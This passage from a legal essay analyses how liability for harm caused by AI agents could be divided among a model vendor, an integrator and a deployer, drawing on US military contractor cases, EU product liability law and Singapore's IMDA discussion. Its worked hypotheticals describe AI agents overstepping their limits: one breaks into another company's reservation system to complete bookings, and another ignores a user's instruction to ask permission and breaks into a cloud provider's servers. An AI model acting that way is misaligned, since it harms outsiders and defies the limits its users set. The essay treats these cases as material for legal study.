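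- Fluor did not escort him to the exit after his shift but relied on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee. Nobody noticed that Nayeb was missing for nearly an hour.

Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under the law of South Carolina, where two Fluor subsidiaries are located. The trial court and the Fourth Circuit ruled for Fluor under the burn-pit rule. On 22 April 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three to set aside that result and let the claims continue.

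Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that no statute or constitutional provision barred the suit. *Boyle* protects a contractor when the government has directed it to do "the very thing" the claim concerns. The military had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had not told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised or let him borrow tools he used to build a bomb. If the Army was right, Fluor had broken the Army's instructions, and it could have obeyed both the Army and South Carolina law by supervising Nayeb. Thomas reasoned that even in a war zone, state law could give way only if the contractor's conduct could fairly count as the military's own.

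Thomas also pointed out that American courts had heard wartime tort claims since the country's early years. In 1804 the Supreme Court made a navy captain, Little, pay damages for seizing a Danish ship. He had followed orders from the Secretary of the Navy, but the orders went beyond what Congress had allowed. In 2008 the Department of Defense had also warned contractors not to expect the government's sovereignty to protect them from accountability for their own actions.

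Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, argued that the Constitution gives the power to wage war to the federal government alone, so no state's tort law should apply. Alito doubted that a trial could judge Fluor's supervision without also judging the military's decisions. Fluor had said it would blame the military for letting Nayeb onto the base, and it might demand sensitive documents and question commanders under oath. A jury might have to assess a policy that accepted some danger to win Afghan support, and judges might have to apply Afghan law.

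Alito also worried about fairness to the contractor. Under South Carolina law, Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the military was partly at fault, because Hencely could not sue the military.

The majority has the stronger argument about supervision. A contractor that ignores the army's safety rules does not advance the army's policy, and protecting that contractor would make the rules easier to ignore. Alito's worry about the trial is still serious. The Army approved Nayeb, and Fluor failed to watch him. Both contributed to the bombing, and a jury cannot easily consider one without hearing about the other.

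The decision also weakens the wartime rules that other appeals courts had developed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026). The service notes that Congress could restore broader protection, as it has already done for contractors involved in atomic weapons testing.

*Hencely* helps to fill a gap left by the international control tests. Under the effective control test, a state often avoids responsibility for an act it did not order because nobody can show that it directed the operation. Under *Hencely*, a contractor that acted without an order cannot defend itself by saying that it followed instructions. The victim must still prove negligence, and the Supreme Court did not find that Fluor had been negligent.

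### The Abu Ghraib verdict

The longest lawsuit over contractors' conduct in Iraq shows how a victim can defeat nearly every such defence and still lose. In 2003 the American military was short of interrogators at Abu Ghraib, so it hired some from CACI, a Virginia company. Between October and December, soldiers and CACI staff abused prisoners there. The three men who eventually won a verdict were a school principal, a fruit seller and a journalist. The abuse they suffered included sexual assault, forced nudity, attacks and threats with dogs, and long periods in painful positions.

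Three former Abu Ghraib prisoners sued the military contractor CACI in 2008. They argued that its interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" prisoners before questioning, not that the interrogators had hurt them personally. A first trial began in April 2024 and ended without a verdict. That November, a second jury found CACI liable for conspiracy to commit torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. It awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, a total of $42 million.

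CACI's main defence on the facts was that it had lent its interrogators to the Army. Under the "borrowed servant" rule, an employer that borrows a worker and controls the work may be liable for the worker's wrongs in place of the lender. Contracts, memoranda and organisation charts all placed the interrogators under military command. But there was evidence that the military had not supervised them adequately, and that the interrogators had been giving instructions to the military police.

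The jurors asked the judge, "Does control mean full control or some control?" She told them to decide whether the Army alone had the power to control the interrogation work or whether CACI had it too. CACI objected that this answer made it too easy to reject the defence. On 12 March, in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026), the Fourth Circuit upheld the answer and the verdict by two votes to one. It noted that courts sometimes hold both employers liable if both controlled the worker.

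There was plenty of evidence that CACI had kept some control. Its site manager, Dan Porvaznik, checked the interrogators' qualifications, watched several interrogations and sometimes reviewed the plans for them. He testified that he would have stopped any session in which he saw physical abuse. The company's headquarters had also received reports of abuse in October 2003 and done nothing to prevent more.

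CACI's *Yearsley* defence also failed. The Fourth Circuit held that a contractor is not protected merely because its conduct fell within the general kind of work the government had hired it to do. CACI had to show that the government authorised the specific acts, and it did not try to. The court cited a ruling over a data breach at the federal government's personnel agency, in which a contractor called KeyPoint could not use the defence because it did not argue that the agency had told it to build a system with security flaws. An AI supplier defending a missing safeguard would face the same difficulty.

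CACI complained in its reply brief that it was "vicariously liable for the vicarious liability of its employees" (CACI Premier Technology, 2025). It meant that its interrogators were liable for what soldiers had done, and that it was then liable for the interrogators. This is accurate, but it does not make the result unfair, because members of a conspiracy are responsible for one another's acts and an employer is responsible for what its staff do in the course of their jobs.

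CACI also tried to pass the cost to the United States, bringing it into the case in 2018 and seeking contribution, indemnity and damages for breach of contract. The trial judge doubted that any government should have immunity from claims over torture, but dismissed CACI's claims because the company had settled its contract disputes with the government. In March 2026 the Fourth Circuit held that the United States was immune, so the claims would have failed even without the settlement. CACI would have had to pay the whole $42 million, although soldiers had carried out the abuse.

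On 28 August, less than six months after upholding the verdict, the Fourth Circuit withdrew its March opinion, reversed the verdict and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* had warned that *Cisco v. Doe*, then before the Supreme Court, might decide the outcome. The Fourth Circuit held that the law under which the men had sued no longer allowed claims like theirs. It did not find that CACI had behaved lawfully or that the Army had controlled the interrogators. The reversal also made CACI's claim against the government pointless, because CACI no longer had a judgment to pay.

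The men had also brought ordinary tort claims under state law but dropped them during the litigation. *Hencely* later removed much of the wartime rule that had threatened such claims. The dismissal leaves the men free in principle to sue again on another basis, but more than twenty years after the abuse they would probably be too late. The withdrawn opinion's reasoning on control and authorisation is no longer binding, though other judges may still find it persuasive.

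### *Cisco v. Doe*

The men's claims depended on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over torts that violate international law. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court had left room for a few modern human rights claims under the statute, and lower courts had since allowed some such claims to continue.

In *Cisco*, followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China's government has persecuted, sued the American technology supplier Cisco Systems in 2011. They alleged that it had developed surveillance technology that helped the authorities identify and arrest them, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). A lower court revived the suit in 2023, but the Supreme Court ended the claims under the statute on 23 June 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. Supreme Court ends suit alleging Cisco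 helped China pursue Falun Gong* (2026).

Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court that courts may not create new claims for violations of international norms. The Court reasoned that almost any such claim affects foreign policy, and that Congress holds the power to create rights to sue. It left open only the possibility of claims for three wrongs that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, violating a promise of safe passage, and infringing an ambassador's rights. The Abu Ghraib plaintiffs then argued that CACI resembled a pirate because it had pursued profit through cruelty and without government authority. The Fourth Circuit rejected the comparison, although in March it had called CACI's conduct modern-day piracy.

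The justices also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover people who only aid and abet torture. The vote was eight to one, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*. One of the Falun Gong plaintiffs had sued two Cisco executives for aiding and abetting torture, so the ruling also protects managers of companies that supply a foreign government with tools for abuse from such claims.

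*Cisco* left the truth of the allegations undecided, and it does not establish that technology companies may help a government persecute people. The plaintiffs are still trying to pursue claims under state law, according to *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2026). For an AI vendor, the ruling matters most if a foreign police force uses its model to track dissidents, who would now have to sue under ordinary tort law or in another country's courts. The reservation company loses little, because it would sue for negligence rather than a violation of international law.

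### Three questions for an AI supplier

*Hencely* and *Boyle* suggest three questions for an AI supplier that says it only did what its customer wanted. Did the customer direct the specific conduct that caused the harm? Did the system meet the customer's specification? Did the supplier disclose the dangers it knew about?

| Question | Model vendor | Software firm | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
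| Did the customer direct the very thing that did the harm? | No, it supplied a model that nobody had asked to break into systems | No, on the facts given | A written order to remove the permission check |
| Did the system meet the specification? | Unclear, and of little help if the model was a standard one | Unclear, but no if the specification included the check | A specification that covered what the agent should do at a closed page |
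| Did the supplier disclose the known danger? | Only in part | Nothing suggests that it told the travel company about the missing check | A full warning before the customer put the agent to work |

The first answer depends on how broadly one describes the customer's instructions. The travel company asked for an agent that makes bookings, and the break-in was an attempt to make one. Fluor could have described its work just as broadly, as running services at Bagram, and CACI did describe its work as interrogation, but neither description covered the conduct the victims complained about. The software firm would have to show that the travel company wanted the permission check removed, not merely that it wanted bookings completed quickly.

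Specifications for AI products are especially difficult because nobody can draw a model's response to a closed booking page the way an engineer draws a hatch that opens outward. Suppose the travel company's contract required the agent to complete 95 percent of the bookings it attempted. An agent that broke into other companies' systems to obtain rooms might meet that target more easily than one that stopped and reported a failure. Like the air conditioner contract, this one would set a result without saying how to achieve it, so the suppliers could have both met the target and taken reasonable care.

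A standard model also resembles a stock helicopter, whose manufacturer *Boyle* would generally not protect. The vendor designed the model for thousands of customers, and none of them chose the features that led to the break-in. If the vendor had tuned the model to the software firm's detailed requirements, it would have a better argument for protection, but only for behaviour those requirements covered. The rule for component suppliers might still protect a vendor that sold a sound model, because that rule does not depend on anyone's orders.

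The vendor is weakest on disclosure. In its own tests, it had seen agents break into other systems, and a customer cannot decide whether to accept a danger if the warning leaves out the most serious results. The vendor might reply that the travel company learned of the problem from the two alerts, but this would help only if the alerts revealed the same danger and arrived while the company could still act. Even then, the travel company's own carelessness would not mean that the vendor had been open about the danger.

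*Boyle* assumes that a supplier deals directly with the government, but the vendor had never heard of the travel company. The vendor could fairly satisfy the warning condition by telling the software firm everything relevant, in a form the firm could pass on. The software firm would then have to warn the travel company about both the model and its own decision to remove the check. If the vendor warned the firm fully but the firm did not pass the warning on, the firm would be responsible for the failure.

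A defence based on disclosure could encourage a vendor to bury the important result among hundreds of trivial ones, so a court should ask whether a customer's engineer would have understood from the disclosure what could happen and when. The defence could also encourage a vendor to test less, because *Boyle* requires a supplier to disclose only the dangers it knows about. Ordinary negligence law reduces this second problem, since a court can ask what a careful vendor would have discovered. The problem matters less here because this vendor did run the tests.

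Suppose instead that the travel company had complained that the permission check slowed the agent down, and had ordered the software firm in writing to remove it after the firm explained exactly what the check prevented. If the customer had been the US government, the firm would have a serious defence under *Boyle*, because the customer chose to remove the check, the product matched the order and the firm gave a warning. With a private customer, the firm would find it much harder to avoid liability to the reservation company.

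### What a private customer cannot authorise

*Boyle* allows federal law to displace state law only where a distinctly federal interest is at stake, such as the government's freedom to choose its military equipment. The U.S. Supreme Court stressed in *Hencely* that this rarely happens in lawsuits between private parties that do not affect the rights and duties of the United States. A travel company's desire for faster bookings is not a federal interest, and no constitutional rule requires state tort law to yield to it.

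*Yearsley* does not fit this case any better. The government had the legal power to flood the family's land and passed that power to its contractor. The travel company has no right to break into another company's reservation system, so it cannot give that right to anyone else. Captain Little had to pay even though he had followed the Secretary of the Navy's orders, and a software firm that followed a travel company's orders would have an even weaker excuse.

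American contractors have a more modest defence in private work. A builder that follows the customer's plans is usually not negligent, unless the plans are so obviously dangerous that a competent builder would refuse. In the altered case, the software firm could say that it had followed the travel company's plan, but it could hardly deny that the danger was obvious, because it had told the company that without the check the agent might break into other systems. The written order would still help to show that the travel company deserved much of the blame.

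Making the suppliers answer for their own carelessness is also less harsh here than it can be for a military contractor, which may be left to pay for an immune government. CACI had no way to recover from the United States, and Fluor might have to pay for the military's share of the fault. In the invented case, the victim can sue all three companies, and none can claim immunity. The suppliers could still be left to pay the travel company's share if it goes bankrupt.

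The defences could apply directly when an AI company supplies the US government. Permission to use a model "for all lawful uses", as the Department of War requested from Anthropic, covers what the customer may do with the model, not how the supplier must build it. A vendor that delivered its standard model on those terms would have little protection under *Boyle* if the model had a hidden flaw. It would have more if the department had told it to remove a particular safeguard, tested the modified model and approved it after reading the vendor's complete test results. Officials would then have made the decision that caused the danger, as they did when they chose the helicopter's hatch.

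Without a defence based on orders, the vendor and the software firm would need other answers to the reservation company's negligence claims. If the $10 million loss is purely financial, the reservation company may have trouble with negligence as well as product liability, because many American courts restrict negligence claims by strangers for losses without injury or property damage. The vendor's incomplete warning harmed the reservation company only if a fuller one would have led somebody to act differently. The travel company's record of ignoring alerts lets the vendor argue that it would not have. That argument is less useful to the software firm, because a working permission check might have stopped the agent even if nobody was reading the alerts.

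## Divide the loss among the liable parties

Suppose that, despite these difficulties, the reservation company proves that the travel company, the software firm and the vendor were all negligent and contributed to its loss. It can still recover its $10 million only once. Legal rules must therefore determine how much the reservation company may collect from each of the three, and how much they may then claim from one another.

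### Attribution does not produce percentages

Attribution makes a state either fully responsible for an act or not responsible at all. In *Nicaragua*, no version of the control tests would have made the United States 40 percent responsible for the contras' killings. Even the *Zafiro* tribunal held the United States liable for all the damage, though it knew that insurgents had done part of it.

Two states can be responsible for the same act, as Russia and Mali might be for a killing by the Africa Corps. Under Article 47 of the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (United Nations, 2001), an injured state may pursue each responsible state but may not recover more than it lost. (This is not the Article 47 that defines mercenaries.) The article leaves open whether a state that has paid can claim from the others. If the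 Africa Corps killed citizens of a neighbouring country, that country could pursue Russia, Mali or both, but Article 47 would not settle how much, if anything, Mali owed Russia.

Article 47 also deals only with states that share one wrongful act, whereas the three companies committed separate wrongs that led to a single loss. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) proposes rules for both situations. Each responsible state would owe the victim full reparation unless its contribution was negligible, and a state that paid in full could claim from the others. Nollkaemper and colleagues find that the commission's work has "little to offer" on sharing responsibility, but under their own rule the amount one state can claim from another also depends on the circumstances of each case.

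The convention on damage caused by space objects has a clear rule. If two states are liable for damage to a third, they divide the compensation according to fault, or equally if their shares of fault can't be established. The injured state can still demand the full amount from either. In other cases, compensation was divided without a general method. The European Court of Human Rights ordered Belgium to pay considerably more than Greece to an asylum seeker whom Belgium had sent to inhumane detention in Greece. Britain and New Zealand paid Australia part of what it had agreed to pay Nauru over the administration of the island. International courts have done little to develop a general method, since they rarely apply even the established principles in this area, according to *Unravelling a paradox of shared responsibility*.

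The most precise figure comes from the Dutch Supreme Court, which in 2019 held the Netherlands liable for part of the loss at Srebrenica because Dutch peacekeepers had not given the men sheltering in their compound the option of staying. The court estimated that the men would have had a 10 percent chance of escaping the killers if they had stayed, and the Netherlands had to compensate for the loss of that chance. A court could treat the vendor's incomplete warning in a similar way. If a fuller warning would have had a 10 percent chance of making somebody act differently, the vendor could owe 10 percent of the loss, or $1 million, instead of the nothing it would owe under ordinary rules on causation.

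There is even less law on dividing responsibility between a state and a company that acted with it. A contributor to Opinio Juris' *General Principles of International Law for Apportioning Responsibility* (2010) called that question "new territory". The shares of liability in an AI supply chain therefore have to come from private law.

### How a court could set the shares

Most American states and many other countries let a court divide a loss by comparing the parties' fault. The American Law Institute recommends considering how each party behaved, including whether it knew of the risk, and how strongly its conduct contributed to the harm. A court applying these factors to the break-in might assign 50 percent of the loss to the travel company, 30 percent to the software firm and 20 percent to the vendor.

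The travel company's share is the largest because it made two mistakes, the second after it had received alerts that something was wrong. The software firm removed a safeguard that might have stopped the agent. The vendor knew the most about the danger but was furthest from the event, and it had disclosed part of what it knew. Another judge could reasonably be harsher on the vendor for not disclosing the rest. Moving ten percentage points from one company to another shifts $1 million of responsibility.

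Other methods would give different results:

- Equal shares, the fallback in the space convention, would charge each company $3.33 million. This saves a long argument about fault but gives a careful company no credit for its care.
- Shares based on control would follow the settings and access rights each company held. The IMDA group suggested that control could guide the division, along with access to information and closeness to the user.
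- Shares based on benefit would follow what each company stood to gain. A vendor that earned a few dollars from the travel company's bookings would pay almost nothing, however badly it had behaved.

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* would have courts consider how far each company took part in the outcome, which comes close to causal contribution. Fault remains the better basis for dividing the loss because it accounts for each company's duties and how badly it broke them. Control is useful evidence of fault, since a company can't have been careless with a setting it could not change.

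A court might also reduce compensation if the victim was careless, as the gym in Australia may have been, since it reportedly had weak authorisation checks. The figures below assume that the reservation company took proper care of its security.

### The same loss under four rules

The software firm's share is $3 million, but it can pay only $1 million. The rule determines who bears the remaining $2 million. All figures in the table are in millions of dollars.

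| Rule | Travel company pays | Software firm pays | Vendor pays | Reservation company receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution to the deployer alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Separate shares | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Joint liability, with the solvent companies sharing the shortfall | 6.43 | 1 | 2.57 | 10 |
| Joint liability, with a cap on what the deployer can recover from the vendor | 8.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 10 |

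**Attribution to the deployer alone.** The law on hired forces would produce this result if it did nothing more than attribute the agent's act to the travel company. The travel company pays the full $10 million. It has a strong reason to limit the agent's credentials and read the alerts, but the suppliers lose nothing when their failures contribute to a break-in. The travel company could try to negotiate for more care from the suppliers when it buys the agent, though a small customer has little influence over a large vendor.

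Nuclear law deliberately uses a similar arrangement. The main international conventions make the operator of a nuclear plant liable without proof of fault and generally shield its suppliers, but they also require the operator to carry insurance or another financial guarantee to cover its liability. Without that requirement, a victim with only one company to sue bears the risk that the company will go bankrupt.

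**Separate shares.** Lawyers call this several liability. Each company owes only its own percentage:

- The travel company owes 50 percent of $10 million, which is $5 million.
- The software firm owes 30 percent, or $3 million, but pays $1 million.
- The vendor owes 20 percent, which is $2 million.

The reservation company receives $8 million and has to absorb the other $2 million. Each solvent company pays only for its own fault, which seems fair to the defendants but not to the reservation company, which had no say in who built the agent. The solvent companies also have no reason to care whether their business partners could pay for the harm they do, and a supplier can take more risks by keeping few assets.

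**Joint and several liability.** The reservation company may collect the whole $10 million from any one of the three, and the company that pays can seek contribution from the others. If the travel company pays, it recovers $1 million from the software firm. The missing $2 million then has to fall on somebody. Under one version of the rule, the travel company and the vendor share it in proportion to their own fault, 50 to 20, or 5 to 2:

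- Travel company: 5 + (5/7 × 2) = 6.43
- Vendor: 2 + (2/7 × 2) = 2.57

Sharing the shortfall this way keeps each company's final bill from depending on whom the victim happened to pursue. Under a simpler rule, the company that paid the victim would recover only the others' original shares and bear the whole shortfall itself. The travel company would end up paying $7 million if the victim collected from it, and the vendor would end up paying $4 million if the victim collected from the vendor.

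Joint liability encourages companies to check their partners. If the travel company had known that it might have to pay for the software firm's mistakes, it might have asked what the firm owned and whether it was insured. The vendor might have refused to supply an integrator with so little money. Such checks would protect outsiders but could keep small, competent firms out of the market.

### The case against joint liability

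The usual complaint about joint and several liability is that a party with a small share of the fault can have to pay nearly all the damages. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood*, decided by Florida's Supreme Court in 1987, a woman sued Disney after her fiancé rammed her car on one of the park's rides. The jury put 85 percent of the fault on the fiancé, 14 percent on the woman and 1 percent on Disney, but Disney had to pay 86 percent of her damages. Florida has since abolished the rule in most cases.

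The vendor could suffer in the same way. If the travel company had gone bankrupt with nothing left, the software firm would still pay $1 million and the vendor would have to pay the other $9 million, four and a half times its share.

States have adopted different compromises. Texas generally imposes joint liability only on a defendant whose share exceeds 50 percent. The travel company, at exactly 50 percent, would not be jointly liable, and the reservation company would get $8 million. California limits defendants to their own shares of damages for pain and suffering but keeps joint liability for financial losses, so the reservation company could collect everything if its negligence claim succeeded.

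The argument for joint liability is stronger for AI agents than it was against Disney, which had not chosen the fiancé as a business partner. The travel company chose the software firm's product, and the software firm chose the vendor's model. Both could ask about finances, insurance and safeguards beforehand, while the reservation company could not. An exception for negligible contributions, like the one Nollkaemper and colleagues propose for states, would protect a company whose part hardly mattered, but not the vendor, whose share was 20 percent.

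A right of contribution is also worth only what the other party can be made to pay. CACI sought contribution from the United States, which claimed sovereign immunity. The software firm has no such immunity, but the travel company's claim against it is worth at most $1 million, however strong the legal argument.

### Caps, indemnities and insurance

Companies usually try to settle these matters in a contract before anything goes wrong. A cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. Suppose the travel company accepted the vendor's standard terms when it installed the agent, as customers often do without the vendor learning who they are. Suppose too that those terms cap every claim against the vendor, including claims for contribution, at $0.2 million.

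The travel company pays the reservation company $10 million. It recovers $1 million from the software firm and $0.2 million from the vendor:

- Travel company: 10 − 1 − 0.2 = 8.8

Compared with joint liability alone, the cap moves $2.37 million from the vendor to the travel company. It takes no money from the reservation company as long as the travel company can pay.

The result changes if the reservation company collects from the vendor. The reservation company never agreed to the cap, so it can demand all $10 million. The cap applies to the travel company's claims against the vendor, so the vendor could still claim back $6.43 million from the travel company and $1 million from the software firm, leaving it to pay its usual $2.57 million. To guarantee that it pays no more than the cap, the vendor would need an indemnity, a promise by the travel company to cover anything the vendor has to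 pay above that amount.

A cap can weaken the vendor's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the vendor could have trained the break-in behaviour out of its model for $1.5 million. Counting this loss alone, retraining would be worth the money if the vendor expected to pay $2 million or $2.57 million, but not if it expected to pay nothing or $0.2 million. A real vendor would count the losses of all its customers, which makes retraining more attractive, but standard terms cap its liability to them too. Tschider, in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that contractual limits on liability distance AI makers from the harm their products cause and make victims less likely to recover compensation.

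Liability caps are defensible. A vendor cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and a customer that gives an agent administrator credentials knows much more than the vendor about the possible loss. A cap also lets the vendor charge less. The case for a cap is much weaker when the vendor knows of a specific danger and does not fully disclose it, because the customer then accepts the cap without knowing what it is giving up. A legislature could sensibly make caps unenforceable against claims that arise from a danger the vendor concealed.

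An indemnity can also protect the deployer. HHQ, a Malaysian law firm, advises deployers to ask the system's supplier to cover harm from an agent that acts outside its instructions. It expects suppliers to resist covering all harm, because the customer writes many of the prompts. The narrower indemnity would probably cover the break-in. But the supplier here is the software firm, which already pays all it has under joint liability, so its indemnity would save the travel company nothing. With a full indemnity from the vendor, the travel company would pay nothing, the software firm $1 million and the vendor $9 million.

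Insurance solves the problem that an indemnity cannot, because it brings in money from outside the chain. If the contract had made the software firm buy $2 million of cover on top of the $1 million it could pay from its own funds, the companies and the insurer would together pay the full shares of $5 million, $3 million and $2 million. The reservation company would then receive its $10 million even if each company owed only its own share.

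Insurance can also improve safety. Without it, the software firm would have little reason to worry about large losses, because its 30 percent share of any loss above about $3.3 million is more than it owns. An insurer that had to pay the rest might ask about permission checks before setting the premium. But insurers have little history to use in pricing agents, and one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. HHQ tells deployers to check that their policies cover harm by AI agents, which is sensible advice for suppliers too. The IMDA group left insurance for later study.

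### Which contract terms reach the victim

The reservation company is not a party to these contracts, so a liability cap between the vendor and the travel company does not bind it. It normally cannot enforce an indemnity between them either, unless the contract or a statute gives it that right. Some terms still affect it indirectly.

| Contract term | Effect between the companies | Effect on the reservation company |
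|---|---|---|
| Cap on liability | Limits what one can recover from another | No limit on its own claim, but the deployer may run out of money sooner |
| Indemnity or agreed shares | Decides who finally pays | None on its claim |
| Duty to buy insurance | Protects the others against a weak supplier | Makes full payment more likely |
| Duty to keep logs | Helps them settle their own dispute | Creates evidence it can ask a court to order |
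| Disclaimer or warning | Tells the customer which risks it is taking | May help a supplier argue that it took care or owed no duty |

Disclaimers are the least predictable of these. Under Singapore law, the contracts around a transaction can influence whether a company owed a duty of care at all, even to an outsider who never accepted the disclaimers. The IMDA group worried that every company in a chain could disclaim responsibility and leave the user with the whole risk. It also thought developers should not overstate an agent's reliability and then rely on sweeping disclaimers.

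A victim who is also a customer may have accepted the liability cap or disclaimer itself, though statutes such as Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act restrict some of these terms. The reservation company has no contract, so it has accepted no such term, but it has to prove negligence because it has no contractual promise to rely on.

### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has chosen joint liability for defective products and extended it to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set that date by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". A product already on the market can come under the new rules if somebody modifies it substantially, and a software update can be enough.

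The European Union's directive on *liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or the supplier's servers. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe, so even complete disclosure would not necessarily have protected the vendor.

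Suppose the agent had also destroyed a holidaymaker's private files. The software firm would be liable as the product's manufacturer if the agent was defective. The vendor would be liable too if a defect in its model made the agent defective. The holidaymaker could collect the whole loss from either. The vendor could escape liability by proving that the defect came from the agent's design or from the software firm's instructions, and it would point to the missing permission check. It might also argue that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but its own test results would defeat that argument.

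The directive would not normally cover the travel company, because it applies to manufacturers, importers and some others in the supply chain, but not to a business that merely uses a product. The holidaymaker could still sue the company under national law. The company's failure to act on the alerts would not reduce what the software firm or the vendor owed the holidaymaker, because under the directive a third party's mistakes do not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim.

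A company that pays can seek recourse from the other liable suppliers. Like Article 47, the directive does not set the shares, which it leaves to national law. It does let a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product agree in advance not to claim against that company. This rule would not help the software firm in the invented case, however small it is, because the firm built the product and did not supply the component.

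Contracts cannot limit a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, and national laws cannot cap it. If the liable companies are insolvent, EU countries may use compensation schemes to pay victims, preferably without public money, but they do not have to create any.

The reservation company cannot recover its own $10 million under the directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes purely financial loss. Even a self-employed person could not claim for property used exclusively for work, or for the destruction of data used even partly for work. The directive does not affect other claims, so the company could still sue for negligence under national law.

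These exclusions limit the number of lawsuits and reflect the fact that businesses can often insure themselves. But they suit AI agents poorly, because an agent with access to other companies' systems is likely to do much of its harm to businesses, and much of that harm will be financial.

### Strict liability or negligence

The IMDA paper tests both approaches on its hypothetical about the assistant that breaks into a cloud provider's servers to book a midnight class. The user, Alice, had told it to get her permission before any high-impact step, but the assistant goes ahead without asking, reasoning that she is asleep and the class may fill up. The break-in prolongs an outage at the provider and exposes other people's documents, and some of those people then lose money to identity thieves.

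Under negligence, the cloud provider would first have to show that the companies behind the agent owed it a duty of care. The group thought harm was foreseeable but doubted that the relationship was close enough, since a duty to everyone an agent might affect would have almost no limit. The provider would also have to show that somebody had been careless. The group accepted that every company might have taken reasonable care, in which case the provider would recover nothing.

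A defendant can be liable even if an agent behaves unpredictably, because Singapore courts generally ask whether the defendant could foresee the type of harm, such as financial loss, not exactly how it came about. Some members of the group went further and argued that companies can foresee harm from unexpected behavior because they already know that agents behave unexpectedly. That argument goes too far if it makes every possible harm foreseeable. The reservation company does not need it, because the vendor had seen break-ins in its own tests.

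Under strict liability, the victim would not have to argue about whether a company took enough care. The IMDA group considered making a defined set of companies liable from the start, so that a victim could claim against any of them and they could divide the bill afterwards. Because that division could take years, one company might pay first and then seek contributions from the others. The group found it hard to say which company should pay first. It could be the richest one or the one closest to the harm. In the invented case, the vendor might be the richest and the travel company the closest to the harm.

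The economic argument for strict liability is that the loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) explain that this is often the AI provider, since users may be unable to detect or fix a defect. But providers do not want open-ended liability for uses they cannot anticipate. Gabison and Xian see contracts as a way to divide that risk, once legislators and courts have made clear who is initially liable.

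Another advantage of strict liability over negligence is that it encourages precautions that courts are poorly placed to assess. A court can judge whether a company removed a permission check, but it cannot easily judge how many hours of research a vendor should have spent on making its model stop at closed pages. A company that pays for every break-in has a reason to find improvements that no court would have thought to demand, and to use agents less where they do more harm than good.

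The main objection is that strict liability treats a company that tested thoroughly the same as one that did not. Some of the Singapore lawyers feared that this would discourage investment in safeguards. That fear is overstated if safeguards work, because a company with fewer break-ins pays less. The size of the damages is a more serious concern. Courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for defective products and unusually dangerous activities, such as storing water in a reservoir that might burst into a neighbour's mine. An AI agent can spread harm much further than a reservoir, and the lawyers disagreed over whether it counts as unusually dangerous.

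Some scholars also defend negligence for the newest models. Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, offers a qualified defence of applying it to the development and release of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, because it is general and flexible. Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. Anat Lior added that a court can sometimes infer carelessness from the event alone, as when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining the software. A court might draw the same inference if an AI booking agent broke into a stranger's computers, but the break-in would not show whether the vendor, the integrator or the deployer had been careless.

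In the invented case, the choice between strict liability and negligence affects the cost and timing of the claim more than the final shares. All three companies were careless, so they would argue over the 50, 30 and 20 split under either approach. Under strict liability, the companies, which hold the evidence, could do so among themselves after the victim had been paid. Under negligence, the reservation company would have to prove much of their fault before it was paid. But when everyone took care, as in the Singapore hypothetical, strict liability makes the businesses that profit from agents pay, while negligence leaves the loss with the stranger who was harmed.

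The IMDA group also discussed compromises. A law could restrict strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer claims, cap the amount, or stop liability after one or two "hops" from the agent. The cloud provider would presumably be one hop away and the victims of identity theft two. A limit on hops would suit the reservation company, since the agent broke directly into its system. A dollar limit might not suit the company, because a legal limit of $4 million, unlike a cap in a contract, would bind it as the victim and leave it $6 million short.

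### Different rules for different settings

*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues against choosing one rule for all AI. American tort law has moved over centuries from many special rules towards a nearly uniform standard of care, and Abraham and Sharkey think the best approach to AI would partly reverse that. It would usually be unworkable to treat all AI as a product, all of it as a service, or all of it as immune, as websites often are for their users' posts. Negligence, product liability, strict liability or a special statute could each apply, depending on what the AI does and what kind of harm it causes.

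They also think the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing why a model did something, is smaller than many scholars suppose. A court can ask whether a company behaved reasonably or whether a product's design was defective without reconstructing the model's reasoning. On this view, the reservation company could rely on the missing check, the ignored alerts and the vendor's test results without having to explain why the agent broke in.

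Different liability rules suit different victims. A holidaymaker who loses private files has neither lawyers nor technical staff, so strict product liability makes sense for that claim. Two large companies that trade through agents every day can bargain over risk and insure against it, so negligence law and their contract may be enough. The reservation company falls between these cases because it is a business but had no chance to bargain with anyone.

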